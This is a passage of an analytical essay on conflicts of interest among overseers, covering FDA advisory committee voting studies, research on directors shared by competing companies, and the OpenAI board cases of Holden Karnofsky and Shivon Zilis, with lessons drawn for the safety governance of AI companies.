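The advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, do work that is closer to AI safety oversight than decisions about pay and takeovers are. Their members judge technical evidence about benefits and dangers, and many of the best qualified have worked for the industry. The FDA does not have to follow their votes but usually does. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports that the FDA declined to approve 67% of the drugs that a committee had voted against.

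Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to the sponsor, the company that wants approval for its drug, with members who had no ties to any company affected. The results depended on what kind of tie it was:

- Members with ties only to the sponsor had odds of voting for it that were 1.49 times as high. (Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.)
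- Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had odds 4.97 times as high.
- Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had odds 1.16 times as high, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), a post on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, gives the same results as probabilities. The chance of voting for the sponsor was 52% for members overall, 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those on only the sponsor's advisory board.

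Experts with more clients vote more like those with none, perhaps because their interests partly cancel out. An expert who works only for the sponsor has a reason to want its drug approved, whereas one who also works for a competitor stands to lose something if the drug takes the competitor's customers. Loyalty may matter as much as money. Someone who has spent years on one company's advisory board knows its staff and has heard its case for the drug many times, but an expert who also advises its competitors has probably heard the case against it too. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who took honoraria from both sides were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties, which fits this account especially well.

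But the same pattern could arise even if money changed nobody's mind. A company presumably invites doctors who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted for it anyway. Experts whom several companies want to hire may be the most eminent in their field, with a reputation to protect and little need for any one client. Pham-Kanter's data can't separate these explanations. They also don't prove that ties to both sides are harmless, since the true effect could be somewhat larger than the estimate of 1.16. The result for advisory boards is much harder to attribute to chance.

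A year earlier, Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) had reported no bias among the experts. It covered 5,719 votes at 316 meetings. Experts with a conflict of interest voted for approval 64.2% of the time and the others 62.6%, a gap that could easily be chance. Without the votes of members who had conflicts, five committee recommendations would have changed, and not all in the same direction. (The institute's own overseers included lawyers from two drug companies, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, although it says that independent reviewers check its work.)

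The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the Searle data for 2002 to 2012, 89.1% of the conflicts involved a competitor and 24.5% involved the sponsor. These add up to 113.6%, so at least 13.6% of the conflicts involved both, which is more than half of those involving the sponsor. Searle compared everyone who had a tie to the sponsor with everyone else, which would largely hide an effect limited to people with ties only to the sponsor.

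After the maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004, critics noted that the FDA had waived its conflict-of-interest rules for four of the six members of the committee that had recommended the drug. In 2007 Congress limited how many members with such waivers could serve. Cooper, who had worked on the Searle report, and Riskind found in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) that Congress's restrictions sharply lowered the average expertise of committee members and led to more votes for approval, the opposite of what their supporters wanted. They also found that the measured effect of money depended on how a conflict was defined. Members with a conflict under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were less likely to. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did.

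If less expert members are easier to persuade, a rule that removes every conflict of interest may make a committee less sceptical. But the drugs under review also vary from year to year, so it is hard to know how much of the rise in approval votes was due to the new members. All of these researchers also measured whether people voted differently, not whether they voted wrongly, and a member who approves more drugs could be biased or could understand the drugs better.

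The FDA's conflict rules may also miss some ties. Its committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who often belong to advocacy groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that took money from drug companies, and at about 11%, the group took money from the company whose product was under review. Committee members often did not disclose these links at the meeting.

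Kanter (who wrote the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz did not test whether these links affected votes. There is a hint of an effect in the Searle report, where patient representatives with a conflict voted for approval 85.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those without one. That gap is much wider than the one among experts, but it is based on few people, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve if conflicts made no difference.

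The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the FDA looks for conflicts by reviewing a form on which committee members list their own financial interests. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the part that should reveal ties through an advocacy group makes up about 2% of the form and does not explicitly mention such groups.

People are also poor judges of whether a tie affects them. The Incidental Economist describes a survey of radiation oncologists in which 5% thought gifts might influence them, while a third thought gifts would influence their colleagues. In another study, doctors attended all-expenses-paid conferences about new drugs. Most had said such trips would not affect what they prescribed, but their prescriptions of the drugs nearly tripled. An overseer who sincerely says that an old friendship makes no difference may therefore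 be wrong.

### Why managers may tell a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that shareholders can be better off with a board that is not fully independent. They built a mathematical model of a company whose directors both advise the chief executive and monitor them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The chief executive knows more about the company than the directors do, and can choose how much to tell them.
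2. Directors who know more give better advice, which the chief executive wants.
3. They are also more likely to notice a plan that suits the chief executive better than the shareholders, and to overrule it.
4. The stricter the board, the more readily it uses what it learns to overrule the chief executive, who therefore has more to lose by being open.
5. Past a certain point the chief executive keeps quiet, and the board can neither advise nor monitor well.

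A simplified version of the mathematics makes the trade-off clearer. Let *a* be what the board's advice is worth to the chief executive, and *b* what the chief executive loses when the board overrules a plan. Let *p* be the chance that an informed board overrules the plan, and *q* the chance that an uninformed one does. The chief executive shares information only if

*a* > *b* × (*p* − *q*).

Suppose that *a* is 2 and *b* is 10. A fairly friendly board overrules the plan 25% of the time if it is informed and 10% if it is not. Informing the board then raises the chief executive's expected loss from being overruled by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. The advice is worth more than that, so the chief executive shares the information. A strict board overrules the plan 60% of the time if it is informed and 20% if it is not. Informing it would raise the expected loss by 4, so the chief executive withholds the information.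 The strict board therefore overrules the plan 20% of the time, compared with 25% for the friendly board, and gives worse advice.

The numbers are invented, and other numbers would give a different answer. For example, a chief executive who cares a great deal about the board's advice will tell even a strict board the truth. The argument also depends on directors needing the chief executive for information. If they can learn what they need from staff, auditors or outside testers, the chief executive's silence harms them much less and the case for a friendly board is weaker.

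Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, used the same reforms, which forced many companies to appoint more outsiders, to test whether the effect of outside directors depends on how hard a company is to understand. They judged this by how many stock analysts covered the company, how much the analysts disagreed and how wrong their forecasts were. After adding outsiders, companies that were easy to understand performed better and those that were hard to understand performed worse. Analysts' forecasts are only a rough guide to what a director can find out, since directors see documents that analysts do not. But the result suggests that one rule on independence will not suit every company.

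Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when a rule change made boards more independent, chief executives appointed more senior managers with whom they already had social ties. This did not happen where the chief executive also gained ties to independent directors, which suggests that one kind of ally can replace the other. The closer ties among managers were associated with better performance only where outsiders had difficulty getting information. A rule that removes the chief executive's friends from the board may therefore lead the chief executive to appoint more friends to management, where they help decide what the board hears.

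*Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) cites some studies in which ties between directors and chief executives improved the board's advice, and others in which they weakened its monitoring. The losses Fracassi and Tate measured are averages, so a company with an unusual need for expert advice could still gain from a director with ties to its chief executive.

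### What carries over to AI safety

Nobody could repeat these studies on the handful of frontier AI companies today. Their boards do not publish how each director voted, and the accidents they are supposed to prevent are rare. The FDA's committees voted on more than a thousand questions in 15 years, with about 13 votes on each. An AI company's safety committee of four or five members might make a few important decisions a year, so one biased vote would matter more and be much harder to detect.

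The findings on pay and dismissal probably apply best to AI oversight, because they concern whether directors will confront a chief executive they like, and a director who wants to delay a release may have to do that. The findings on company value are a weaker guide because researchers counted a board as effective if shareholders gained. A board that releases a dangerous model early might also raise the share price, at least until something goes wrong. A safety committee that delayed a profitable model for good reasons would count as ineffective by that measure.

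Coles and colleagues' measure works badly at a company whose founder still runs it. Anthropic has had the same chief executive since it began, so almost every director would count as co-opted, even those elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive's influence over a director's selection matters more than when the director joined, and a trust or nonprofit parent could reduce that influence by finding its own candidates. But the trust or parent could still choose enthusiasts. For example, a company or its parent could fill a safety committee with experts who have said for years that the risks are small, and each of them might pass every formal test of independence.

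Adams and Ferreira's argument seems weaker for a committee whose main power is to stop a release. In their model, managers share information because they want advice. Managers may want only permission from a safety committee. If so, a friendly committee would learn no more than a strict one and would object less. Expertise could help, because managers have more reason to consult someone who can tell them why a safeguard failed. Expertise raises *a* in the inequality without making the committee more lenient. Requiring staff to report certain results directly to the committee would also help, because the chief executive would no longer decide whether the committee sees them.

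None of these researchers measured the effect of a director's marriage to an executive at a rival. The exchanges' rules disqualify directors whose close relatives run the company, so studies of conventionally independent directors leave out the closest family ties, and those studies didn't examine ties to rivals. The nearest evidence comes from the drug committees, where Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among members with ties to the sponsor's competitors. But a consulting fee is a much weaker tie than a marriage and is easier to give up.

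Whether a researcher has financial ties to one lab or several may matter more. If the pattern in the drug committees holds for AI, a researcher who advises several labs would judge any one of them more fairly than a researcher who owns shares in that lab alone. But the adviser would also know the secrets of competing labs and have more opportunities to pass them on.

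## Do directors shared by competitors leak secrets?

Someone who sits on the boards of two competitors hears both companies' plans, but nobody records what they tell one company about the other. Economists therefore look for indirect signs of leakage, such as products that become more alike or profits that change when two companies stop sharing a director. The two most detailed studies seem to contradict each other. *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding* (Cabezon and Hoberg, 2026) found that companies whose competitors share many directors become less distinctive and earn less. *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (Poberejsky, 2025) found that a company earns less after it stops sharing a director with a rival.

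Competitors often share directors, although Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally forbids it. In Cabezon and Hoberg's sample, 18.3% of companies shared a director with at least one direct competitor. *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025), which included private companies, found 2,309 cases of one person sitting on the boards of two direct competitors. *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem* (Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) concludes that companies routinely break the rule, though some shared directors may fall under its exemptions for small overlaps.

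### Apple and Google

In 2008, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google and a director of Apple, and Arthur Levinson sat on both boards. The two companies were developing rival software for mobile phones. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, publicly accused Schmidt of helping Google develop phones that "physically, technologically and spiritually resembled the iPhone." The accusation is weak evidence of a leak, because Jobs was an angry competitor and by then anyone could buy an iPhone and study it.

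There is better evidence that the link helped the companies avoid competing for engineers. In March 2007 Jobs complained to Schmidt that Google was trying to hire Apple's staff. "I would be very pleased if your recruiting department would stop doing this," he wrote. Poberejsky's *Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation* (2023), an earlier and longer version of his study, reports that Schmidt passed the complaint to Google and told Apple what Google's internal investigation had found. The Justice Department investigated several technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's employees, and a settlement barred them from making such agreements. Schmidt left Apple's board in August 2009, and Levinson left Google's two months later.

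The case does not show that the interlock was necessary, because two chief executives can email each other without sharing a board. But *Collusion through Common Leadership* (Herrera Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager, 2025) compared many pairs of companies and found collusion more often among pairs that shared leaders than among pairs that did not, where the rate was 1.2%. How closely the companies competed did not explain the difference.

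Jobs's two complaints describe different dangers. If Schmidt did carry Apple's designs to Google, he made the companies' products more similar and their competition fiercer. By helping to stop the recruiting, he reduced competition between them. Copying tends to lower profits and reduced competition tends to protect them, so directors could be passing on confidential information whether a study of profits alone finds that they rose or fell.

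### How Cabezon and Hoberg looked for leaks

Cabezon and Hoberg's sample covers 4,260 American companies from 1990 to 2019. To identify competitors, they used software to compare the product descriptions in the companies' annual reports. They treated a pair as direct competitors if its similarity score was in the top 1% of all pairs. Each company therefore has its own list of competitors, which changes from year to year.

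They then measured how densely shared directors connect those competitors. Ten competitors, for example, form 45 pairs, so if two of the pairs share a director, the density is 2/45, or 4.4%. The average in their earlier draft, Cabezon and Hoberg (2023), was 1.2%. The measure leaves out the company's own directors because Cabezon and Hoberg wanted to know whether leaks among competitors can hurt a company that has no link to them.

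Cabezon and Hoberg compared each company with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected all companies at once. When a company's competitors had become more densely connected, its products grew more similar to theirs. Its return on assets (operating profit as a share of everything the company owns) fell, and so did its market value relative to the book value of its assets. It spent more on research and development without obtaining more valuable patents. Cabezon and Hoberg call this "innovation herding" and suggest that companies were spending money to catch up with ideas already circulating.

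The effects are small. In the draft, a typical difference in density (one standard deviation) went with a fall in return on assets of about a tenth of a percentage point, compared with an average return of 9.2%. The largest estimate, about seven-tenths of a point, came from a test that used only indirect links, where two competitors have no director in common but each shares one with the same third company. Neither competitor chooses the third company's board, so a competitor's troubles are less likely to explain the link.

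Companies in trouble might seek out well-connected directors, so the trouble could be the cause of the connections. To address this, the published study relies on two changes that individual companies did not control. One came in 2004, when Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, began recommending that they withhold votes from directors with more than six seats on public companies' boards, or more than three if the director was also a chief executive. This changed how densely competitors were connected, and Cabezon and Hoberg found that the resulting changes in density had the same effects on products, profits and the value of innovation.

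The other change was the spread of laws letting companies waive their claim to business opportunities. By 2016 eight more states had followed Delaware. Cabezon and Hoberg reasoned that directors who feared lawsuits less would share information more freely. In the draft, the fall in profits was about twice the average estimate where many of a company's competitors were registered in waiver states, and indistinguishable from zero where few were. Cabezon and Hoberg counted every company in a waiver state, whether or not it had adopted a waiver, because a company's decision to adopt one could reflect its circumstances.

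The legal reasoning is weaker than the statistics, because a waiver does not permit a director to pass on confidential information. Directors may still have felt safer doing so, since a leak is hard to prove and the waiver leaves the company one fewer claim to bring. The waivers could also have changed which investments directors made, and those investments might have made rivals' products more similar without any leak.

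Cabezon and Hoberg also tried to track individual ideas, using 699 phrases from annual reports that name particular technologies, such as gene editing, cloud computing or flat panel displays (the draft had 352). They checked whether a company began to mention a technology after its direct competitors had. Companies often did, and the pattern was stronger where shared directors connected the competitors more densely, and stronger still where many of those competitors were in waiver states. The draft's test compared companies within the same technology and year, so a general rise in interest in cloud computing would not produce the result.

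This test shows that ideas spread faster where competitors share directors, and it is the closest anyone has come to observing ideas move between boards. It doesn't show that the ideas were secret, because the competitors had already named the technology in a public document the year before. A director who then recommended it to another board may have been passing on good advice about public information.

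### Why companies would put up with it

Cabezon and Hoberg use a simple model to explain why companies might keep appointing shared directors even if those directors reduce profits.

Suppose that companies A and B know technology 1, while C and D know technology 2. Each technology makes one product, which has its own market. The price in each market is 12 minus the total number of units sold, and production costs nothing. A company that sells *x* units while its rivals sell *y* earns (12 − *y* − *x*)*x*, which is highest when *x* = (12 − *y*)/2. If *n* identical companies all do this, each sells 12/(*n* + 1) units at a price of 12/(*n* + 1), and earns

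(12/(*n* + 1))².

A company therefore earns 16 in a market with one rival, 9 with two and 5.76 with three. The table shows each company's total profit from both markets.

| What leaks | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| A obtains technology 2 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 59 |
| A and C exchange technologies | 18 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 54 |
| All four obtain both | 11.52 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 |
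| All except A obtain both | 5.76 | 14.76 | 14.76 | 14.76 | 50.04 |

A gains 9 if it alone obtains the other technology. A director who sits on the boards of both A and C may carry information both ways, but both companies still gain, with earnings rising from 16 to 18 each, at the expense of B and D, which fall to 9. If B and D respond by sharing a director of their own, all four companies earn 11.52, less than at the start.

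No company gains by refusing on its own to share directors. If A refuses, its technology still spreads, because B knows it too. A would then face three rivals in its only market and earn 5.76, about half what it earns by sharing directors. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does the best it can given what the others do, and all of them end up worse off.

The trap depends on rivals having the same ideas at about the same time. If each of the four companies had a different technology, each would earn 36 as its only seller. Sharing everything would reduce that to 23.04, and a company could avoid the loss by staying out, since nobody else could leak its idea. Cabezon and Hoberg think simultaneous invention is normal, and cite a 1922 survey that documented 148 cases, including the telephone and the typewriter. In the draft, most effects were stronger where competitors' products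 were already alike, as the model predicts.

Customers benefit from this at first. When all four companies know both technologies, the price in each market falls from 4 to 2.4 and sales rise from 8 units to 9.6. But the companies have less reason to invent. In an extended version of the model, they spend more on turning known technologies into products and less on finding new ones.

### What happens when a company loses its link

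Poberejsky instead studied links that disappeared. When Hewlett-Packard bought Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a computer-services company, in 2008, it dissolved the EDS board. The 12 directors had seats at 21 other companies, each of which lost its link to EDS but kept its director. This let Poberejsky separate the value of the link from the value of the person, which a study of directors' resignations could not do.

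He used only takeovers in which the buyer acquired the whole company and dismissed its entire board. In his data, 744 companies lost a link to a company in their own sector this way, and 2,512 lost a link to one in another sector. Compared with the second group, the companies that lost a link to a rival saw their return on assets fall by about 3 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of their earnings. They did not make up the loss in the following five years. (The longer version adds up returns over time, so this may be a single loss that companies never recovered, not a new one every year.)

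The companies behaved as if they valued the link they had lost. A company's chance of creating a new link to a rival rose from about 0.5% in a normal year to about 2% just after the takeover. The director who had lost the other seat also became more likely to leave.

Poberejsky thinks a shared director helps rivals avoid pursuing the same projects. A director of two drug companies who knows that one is close to a breakthrough can steer the other towards a different project, so that it doesn't lose a race for the patent. When a company stopped sharing a director with a rival, its patents became more similar to the rival's. In the narrow fields where both had been working, it produced 17% fewer patents over five years, and each was worth about 30% less.

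A takeover removes the shared director, but it also gives the rival a new owner, which may have more money and different plans. The rival's closest competitors are likely to suffer most. Poberejsky allows for changes that affect a whole sector in a given year, but not for this greater effect on close competitors. The new owner could also explain why the patents converged, since Poberejsky compares the company's patents with those of the business that was taken over. However, he finds similar results for profits when directors die, which does not strengthen a rival.

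### Can both studies be right?

A and C in the table could both be true, because one shared director can help the two companies involved while hurting the rest of the market. Poberejsky measures what a company loses when it stops sharing a director with a competitor, while Cabezon and Hoberg measure what happens to a company when its competitors share directors.

In their draft, Cabezon and Hoberg also examined companies' own links to competitors and found no clear effect on their profits. If a link were worth 3 percentage points, some of that should have shown up. However, they did not observe links ending suddenly, and a company that has come to rely on a director's information may lose more when it stops than it gained when it began. Poberejsky studies only links that end, so he has to assume that the loss equals the gain.

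The researchers also define rivals differently, which might explain why their results differ. Poberejsky's main comparison counts any two companies in the same sector, many of which would not be direct competitors by Cabezon and Hoberg's stricter test. Cabezon and Hoberg found that among more distant companies, with similarity scores in the top 5% but outside the top 1%, shared directors were associated with higher profits and more distinctive products. Poberejsky's sector links could include many links between such companies. But he also found that profits fell most when a company lost a link to a close rival, which counts against this explanation.

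The two studies do seem to disagree about convergence. In one, shared directors make rivals more alike, and in the other they keep rivals different. This might be partly because one study measured products and the other patents, and two companies could sell similar phones while patenting different parts of them. But Cabezon and Hoberg found both that products converged and that technologies spread.

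Poberejsky better isolates the effect of losing a shared director, while Cabezon and Hoberg better identify which companies compete. Neither has settled whether shared directors raise or lower profits, but both explanations require confidential information to pass between companies. A director who steers one company away from a project because a rival is about to succeed has used the rival's secret, even if both companies benefit. Poberejsky's results therefore should not reassure a board that wants to keep its plans private.

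### Links between companies that do not compete

The risk is easier to accept when the companies sell different things. A director of both a chip designer and a medical-device maker can tell each about the other's technology without helping a competitor. Cabezon and Hoberg's results fit this, since denser director links among companies with less similar products also went with more valuable patents.

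Other research has found similar results but does not separate competitors from other companies. Faleye, Kovacs and Venkateswaran (2014), in *Do Better-Connected CEOs Innovate More?*, found that companies whose chief executives had more personal connections spent more on research and obtained more and better patents. In Poberejsky's data, however, losing a director shared with a company outside its own market did not reduce a company's patenting, even when both companies worked on similar technology. He suggests that companies that do not compete need a shared director less because they can talk to each other or sign an agreement.

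### Investors who back rivals

Competitors often share a director because they share an investor. Many of the directors Miles and colleagues identified are partners at investment funds with stakes in competing companies. Stanford Law School's *Award-Winning Antitrust Study Finds Competitors Share Directors Far More Often* reports the researchers' view that overlapping board roles can expose sensitive information and weaken the incentive to compete.

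The worked example shows why an investor with shares in both companies might not mind a leak. Suppose a fund owns a tenth of A and a tenth of C. If C's technology leaks to A but A's doesn't leak to C, C's profit falls from 16 to 9 and A's rises from 16 to 25. Their combined profit rises from 32 to 34, so the fund gains while C's other shareholders lose. A director from that fund has a conflict of interest even if they sit only on C's board.

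Startups may still want shared investors. Cabezon and Hoberg cite research by Eldar, Grennan and Waldock suggesting that waivers of business opportunities help companies raise money from venture capital firms, which often invest in several companies in one field. A founder who insisted on an investor with no other interests in the field might get less money or less useful advice. The evidence shows that shared investors have the opportunity, and sometimes the motive, to pass on secrets, but not how often they do.

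### What carries over to AI labs

These estimates don't apply directly to frontier AI. If a lab has four close competitors, they form only six pairs, so a single director shared by two of them would produce a density of 17%. The highest density in Cabezon and Hoberg's draft was 5%, after they capped extreme values. They also found stronger effects in markets with more companies, and Poberejsky found that losing a link mattered less in markets that a few companies dominated, perhaps because those companies have other ways to coordinate. Return on assets is also a poor measure of a lab that spends billions of dollars before it earns them back, and patent data won't include training methods that the lab keeps secret.

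AI labs nonetheless meet some of the conditions for herding. In the draft, products converged among companies that reported spending on research, but hardly at all among the others. AI labs spend heavily on research, hire from the same small group of people and read the same papers, so they probably often have similar ideas at about the same time.

Ideas can spread between AI labs in many ways besides shared directors. A researcher who changes jobs can rebuild a training method from memory, which few directors could do, and a published paper reaches every lab at once. Cabezon and Hoberg found that shared directors had a greater effect when companies lost coverage by stock analysts and outsiders knew less about them. By the same logic, a shared director would matter least for techniques that are already circulating and most for information that stays near the top of a company, such as a launch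 date, the budget for the next model, or the news that an expensive project has failed.

A ban on shared directors would not cover informal ties between directors. Cabezon and Hoberg repeated their analysis using directors of competing companies who had worked at the same third organization, such as a charity, a university or a club. The results were broadly similar, but such ties tend to occur where competitors also share directors, so their effects are hard to separate. Former colleagues on the boards of different labs could therefore pose some of the same risk.

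None of these researchers measured leaks of safety findings, which could have quite different effects. A product feature is worth less to a company once its rival has it, but a lab may lose little if a rival learns that a safeguard they both use does not work. The leak might not affect either company's patents or profits, although the rival could use the warning to win customers. A shared director might also persuade both labs to delay a risky release. That could make the public safer, but to a competition authority it would look much like the agreement over Apple's engineers.

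## What happened when overseers of AI companies had ties to rivals?

Studies of hundreds of companies can suggest that directors leak information, but they can't show what a particular director told a competitor. More detailed evidence is available about OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit put private messages and sworn testimony from several former directors into the public record. That evidence shows how some ties to rivals began, who knew about them and what colleagues did, but it shows much less about whether the ties did any harm.

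### Holden Karnofsky and the founders of Anthropic

In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky had close ties to people at OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A critic later objected that the published account of the grant did not indicate that any of the three men had stayed out of the decision. The danger at that point was that Karnofsky would be too generous to OpenAI, or too lenient with it once he was a director, and no competitor was involved.

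In 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, founded Anthropic. Karnofsky was married to Daniela, so he was on OpenAI's board while his wife and brother-in-law were building a rival. He left the board that year, citing the potential conflict of interest. The three-year grant had already ended, so he might have left soon anyway.

Nothing public suggests that Karnofsky told Anthropic anything confidential, though it is unclear whether OpenAI withheld any papers from him before he left. At first he would have had little to add, because Dario Amodei had recently led research at OpenAI and presumably knew its methods better than any outside director. The risk would have grown if Karnofsky had stayed on OpenAI's board, because he would have kept learning about the company while Amodei's knowledge went out of date.

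After his departure, the two boards were still linked through a funder, Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked there, joined OpenAI's board in late 2021, and some observers have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. Luke Muehlhauser, who still worked for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. This was not an interlock, since nobody sat on both boards and Open Philanthropy did not compete with either company.

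Karnofsky later wrote that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. She had pledged to give away 80% of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge was not legally binding. According to Fortune (2025), he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models. He had left OpenAI's board more than three years earlier, so most of what he had learned there probably had little commercial value by then.

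### Shivon Zilis as a go-between

Shivon Zilis had ties to Musk before she joined OpenAI's board. She was a venture investor when she began advising OpenAI in 2016, unpaid and for about ten hours a week. She met Musk there and began working for him as well the following year, advising on AI at companies including Tesla and Neuralink.

In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued over whether to create a for-profit arm and who would control it. Shivon Zilis carried messages between Elon Musk and the others. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes her testimony that they were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". But some information did not get through to OpenAI. That August, Zilis wrote that Musk had put his quarterly donation of $5 million on hold and that OpenAI's leaders would probably realize it within days. *Musk's biggest loyalist became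 his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) notes that Musk did not tell them until more than a week later.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Shivon Zilis then texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. He answered "close and friendly" and added that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*, Zilis explained that Musk was still meeting the other founders and giving money, and she wanted to know whether "in his heart of hearts" he wished to continue. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that she had not remembered this context in her earlier deposition.

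The text is the most damaging evidence against her, but she sent it in 2018, two years before she became a director. At the time, she was an unpaid adviser to OpenAI and an employee of Musk's. The text shows that she was willing to pass information to him then, but not that she did so after 2020, when she owed OpenAI a director's duty of loyalty.

OpenAI itself also gave Musk some information in those years. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk was still paying for OpenAI's offices, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep him informed. The judge wrote in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) that people close to Musk "received intel on OpenAI's plans", but she did not say whether they had OpenAI's permission.

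### What her colleagues knew

Altman invited Zilis to join the board in 2020. A summary of Musk's complaint in a court order published by Law360 dates her membership from March 2019, which would still be a year after the text. In 2021 she had twins with Musk by IVF. She and Musk had agreed to keep this confidential, and she did not even tell her own father. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, knew that she had children but not who their father was.

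In July 2022 a Business Insider reporter called to tell her that the outlet was about to reveal the relationship. She phoned her father and then Altman. Until then, she alone had decided whether OpenAI's board needed to know about it. Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance expert at Tufts University, thinks directors who are unsure whether they have a conflict of interest should not make that judgement themselves.

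Zilis had reasons for secrecy unrelated to OpenAI. She testified that being publicly linked to Musk would have exposed her children to serious security risks. But she could have told the board's lawyer in confidence that she had a close personal tie to Musk, without mentioning the children.

Several directors wanted her to leave once they knew. Brockman asked her about the relationship, and she told him it was platonic. He testified that he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, won the other directors over by arguing that she was useful in dealing with Musk's complaints about the company. The board put the question to a vote, he said, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. He also said they had trusted her to keep the conflict under control.

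The board therefore kept her partly because of the relationship that made other directors uneasy. Accounts of the vote do not mention any conditions, such as recusal from decisions in which Musk had an interest. The decision was easier to defend in 2022, when Musk had not yet founded an AI company to compete with OpenAI. But he was already attacking OpenAI in public, ran a company that employed AI researchers, and had previously tried to hire OpenAI's staff.

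Zilis also described how the same board handled a different kind of conflict of interest. OpenAI was considering a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest. They disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis was still uneasy, and Local News Matters reports that she thought the proposal had come "super out of left field". The other directors could not tell from the recusals whether they would have seen the proposal if Altman and Brockman had owned nothing in Helion.

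### The Microsoft vote and her resignation

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in exchange for a share of future profits and wider rights to its technology. Zilis voted for the deal, as she had for a Microsoft deal in 2021. Musk had already complained to Altman that OpenAI's rising valuation felt like a "bait and switch", and he later made the 2023 deal central to his lawsuit.

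The vote is the best evidence that Zilis did not simply do what Musk wanted. It does not show whether she kept the terms to herself, and they would have interested anyone planning a competitor. Lopatto suspects that Zilis told Musk something about the Microsoft deals. The suspicion is reasonable because the two had children together and saw each other often, but Lopatto cites no message in which she told him.

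Altman learned in early 2023 that Musk was starting a rival. Zilis said in her deposition that Altman had phoned to ask about it, and that she had told him it was time for her to resign if it was true. By the trial she no longer remembered the call. But in texts that February, she told a friend, "Have to resign OpenAI board btw," because Musk's effort had "become well known". She added that there was nothing to be done when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and plans to recruit from OpenAI. She left the board in March, and Musk's company, xAI, became public knowledge that year.

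According to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*, OpenAI alleged that Zilis had known about the rival before the public did. Her wording fits that, since it suggests she resigned because other people had found out, not because she had just learned of it herself. But the texts do not show how long she had known. Even a few weeks could have mattered if she was reading OpenAI's plans while Musk was recruiting its researchers. In that case, her silence could have harmed OpenAI even if she leaked nothing to Musk.

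### Two accounts of the same messages

At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyers presented Zilis as Musk's source inside the company, arguing that she had kept him informed of its decisions after he left (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, Dworetzky and Harris, 2026) reports that William Savitt, one of the lawyers, said her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to pass on information, "which she did".

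When a lawyer asked Zilis whether funnelling information to Musk had been part of her job while she was on OpenAI's board, she answered, "Certainly not." She said that she had not discussed her work at OpenAI with him after joining the board, and that her allegiance was to "the best outcome for AI for humanity". A director could use such an allegiance to justify either loyalty to OpenAI's mission or helping a competitor that she thought would serve humanity better.

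Musk sued in August 2024, and the main claims would fail if, more than three years before that, he had known or should have known what OpenAI was doing. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to argue that Zilis and others had kept him well informed, and Musk had reason to deny it. Zilis was also a plaintiff until she dropped out before the trial.

The messages reporters have described concern money, corporate structure and hiring. None shows Zilis passing on a safety finding, but neither side had much reason to look for evidence of that, because the dispute was about whether OpenAI had misused charitable donations.

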